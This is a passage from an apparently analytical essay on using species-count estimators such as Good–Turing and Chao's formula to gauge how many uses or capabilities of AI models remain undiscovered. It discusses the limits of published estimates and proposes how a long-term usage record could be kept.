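| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | Applications named | Estimated total |
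|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 165 | 714 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 322 | 1,339 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 1,432 | 1,706 | 437 | 1,918 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 696 | 3,013 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 17 | 48 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 21 | 37 |

ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o, but its estimated total is lower because it repeated itself more. Li and colleagues conclude that models typically express only 20–50% of their knowledge, but in their theorem results, seven of the nine models had already named more than half of their estimated total.

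The long forecasts are doubtful. Li and colleagues hid part of their data and accurately predicted it from the rest, but these tests went no further than three times the observed sample, while the totals in the table go 100 times further. Some of the totals also contradict each other. The estimated total for DeepSeek-V3 is 241 results with "theorem" in their names, but only 203 on a broader list that also includes lemmas, laws and formulas. The totals for Gemini have the same problem, as do those for a small Mistral model, which are 1,723 diseases of particular body parts but only 1,276 diseases of all kinds.

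Even an accurate total would measure how varied a model's answers to one question are, not how much it knows. A version of Llama with only 3 billion parameters has an estimated total of 1,331 theorems, more than six times Claude's, but it is unlikely to know more mathematics. Claude probably kept listing the same famous theorems and would have recognised many others if asked about them. Li and colleagues also point out that a model can name a theorem without understanding it.

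The list of applications looks closest to an estimate of undiscovered uses, but the researchers accepted any fluent suggestion, real or imagined, without checking that it would work. Somebody would still have to try Claude's 3,013 ideas. This kind of sampling also can't show how a model would respond if asked differently. A researcher could have asked GPT-3 the same multiplication question a million times, getting a direct answer each time, without learning that it did better when it worked step by step.

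### Estimating how many good instructions are missing

In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) estimated how much better a fixed model's prompt could get, which is closer to the model's overhang. They broke prompts into the smallest pieces that reliably improve a model's results, such as an instruction to avoid filler words. They collected pieces from the web, from a language model's suggestions and from prompts that an existing program had improved. They used Chao's formula to estimate how many pieces they had missed, based on those that turned up only once or twice. They then plotted how much the known pieces improved the score and extended the curve to cover the missing ones.

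Spangher and colleagues tested this estimate on earlier stages of their own searches, and the error was negligible up to eight pieces ahead. Their prompts also matched or beat those from existing methods on six tests, by up to 14%. But the estimate covers only what the same three sources would eventually supply. It leaves out anything that doesn't break into pieces, such as the tone of a prompt, and it assumes that the curve levels off. A missing piece could also be worth far more than any known one. The researchers tried to estimate that risk from the most valuable pieces they had found, but the calculation failed.

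The prompt "Let's think step by step" would have been such a piece for text-davinci-002. Someone who had collected only ordinary instructions about format and style would have predicted that further gains would be small, but this prompt produced a very large one.

### Where one use ends and another begins

Efron and Thisted counted "girl" and "girls" as two words. It is harder to decide whether two uses of a model are different. Indexing a Welsh parish register could count as a new use or as the same use as indexing an English one, and the estimate depends heavily on such choices. If an analyst split 20 of the kinds seen twice in the invented log into two kinds each, 160 kinds would appear once and 20 twice, and Chao's limit would rise from 180 to 640.

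There is no correct number of uses, but the estimates can still be useful if analysts choose a counting rule before they look at the data and keep to it. They could count two uses as one if anyone who knew the first would arrive at the second without a new idea. With the same rule every year, a fall in the estimate would be informative even if the total was not. The Good–Turing share is also less sensitive to the choice of rule, rising only from 1.2% to 1.6% in this example.

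### Users are not a random sample

The formulas assume that future observations resemble past ones. Efron and Thisted warned that their forecast would fail if the newly discovered Shakespeare consisted of business letters. Users of AI also repeat their own habits and copy each other. If an archivist posts a clever method and a thousand people adopt it, the method no longer counts as rare, so the model looks more thoroughly explored than it is.

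Part of this problem can be fixed. Eriksson notes that butterflies of one species tend to appear together, so it makes more sense to treat each day's catch, rather than each butterfly, as an independent observation. He shows that Good and Toulmin's sum still works for groups of observations, as long as the groups are limited in size. Similarly, analysts could choose people at random, count each use once per person and ask where the person learned it.

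Such corrections don't help with people who haven't started using the model, or with tools that don't exist yet. Eriksson imagines a country where all the animals live in one cave, so an explorer finds either none or all of them. Nothing seen outside the cave would help predict how many are inside. If a new scaffold let a model handle a whole class of jobs for the first time, the model's earlier uses would be similarly unhelpful for predicting how many jobs that class contained.

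### A few uses may have most of the value

In the formulas, a way of writing limericks and a cure for a disease each count as one kind. If most of the value comes from a few uses, 180 undiscovered kinds could be worth almost nothing, or more than the other 400 combined.

Analysts can weight the Good–Turing estimate by value. Suppose the 120 tasks whose kinds appeared only once produced 5% of all the time saved in the log. By the same reasoning, about 5% of the time saved by the next few tasks should come from new kinds of task. This works if the value is spread over many tasks, but it would miss a single enormous success outside the sample.

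It would also miss the value that a use gains by spreading. When Craven began giving aspirin to prevent heart attacks, that use would have appeared in a national log of prescriptions as rare and of little total value. The best answer is to treat the kinds of use seen only once as candidates and test whether many other people could benefit from them. Testing 120 rare uses is manageable, and it would find some valuable ones that no formula could pick out.

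### Kauffman's screwdriver

Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, says that no one could list an object's possible uses in advance. In *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013), he argues that the uses of a screwdriver are indefinite in number and have no natural order, so no step-by-step procedure could find them all. *A Holistic, Non-algorithmic View of Cultural Evolution* (2014) gives the example of tying a screwdriver to a stick, spearing fish with it and renting it out for 5% of the catch, an idea that nothing in a description of the screwdriver would lead to.

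In *Physics and Five Problems in the Philosophy of Mind* (2009), Kauffman argues that nobody can assign probabilities to the new functions that existing organs could take on in evolution, because nobody has a full list of them. To calculate the chance of getting five heads in ten coin tosses, for example, one needs to know all the possible results. If this is also true of AI models, an estimate of their undiscovered uses would have no basis.

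The estimators don't need a list of the undiscovered uses. Corbet had no list of the butterflies he had failed to catch. Bunge and Fitzpatrick (1993) explain in their review of these methods, *Estimating the Number of Species*, that people only need to recognise a kind once they have seen it and match it with others of the same kind. The Good–Turing argument about the last observation works without anyone naming an unseen use, whereas for forecasts of rare failures, testers have to say in advance which behaviour they are looking for.

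A second part of Kauffman's argument, that new uses can create further possibilities, is harder to answer. The example in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012) is the swim bladder, which developed from the lungs of early fish. Once it existed, other creatures could evolve to live inside it. Similarly, once archives have indexed their parish registers, someone could use a model to follow families from one county to another. That use could not have appeared in any log before the indexes existed, so a formula that assumes a fixed set of uses would leave it out.

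The estimates therefore work best as lower limits and over short periods, before many new possibilities have opened up. Good told Bunge and Fitzpatrick that usually only an approximate lower limit is possible. Kauffman's argument is another reason to expect the true number of uses to be higher than estimated.

### The record that would allow a real estimate

The most useful evidence would be a dated record of when each use of a model first appeared, over years in which the model stayed in service with the same weights. The usage data AI companies publish can't provide this, because the companies sort requests into fixed lists of tasks and the models keep changing.

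| What to record | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| The date of every appearance of each kind of use, including the first | To count the kinds seen once and twice, and to test earlier forecasts |
| How many people are using the model and for how long | To tell a shortage of new uses from a shortage of people looking |
| Whether each person thought of the use or copied it | To separate discovery from adoption |
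| The tools and scaffolds available at the time | To see which discoveries followed a new tool |
| Attempts that failed | To measure the effort behind each discovery |
| Whether the use worked, and what it was worth | To tell whether later discoveries are worth less |

Researchers could then use the first year to forecast the second, the first two to forecast the next two, and so on. In the invented log, the two forecasts are nearly the same for the first additional year, but after three additional years they differ by 50 new kinds (156 and 206). Chance alone would typically change the count by about 14. Errors in the starting estimates would make this difference harder to detect, so a real study would need a log of far more than 10,000 tasks, but it might not need to last for decades.

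An AI company could keep such a record if it left one model unchanged and its users agreed to take part. A few hundred archives could also start now, before any halt, by downloading an open-weight model, agreeing to keep using it for five years and writing down each new thing they manage to do with it.
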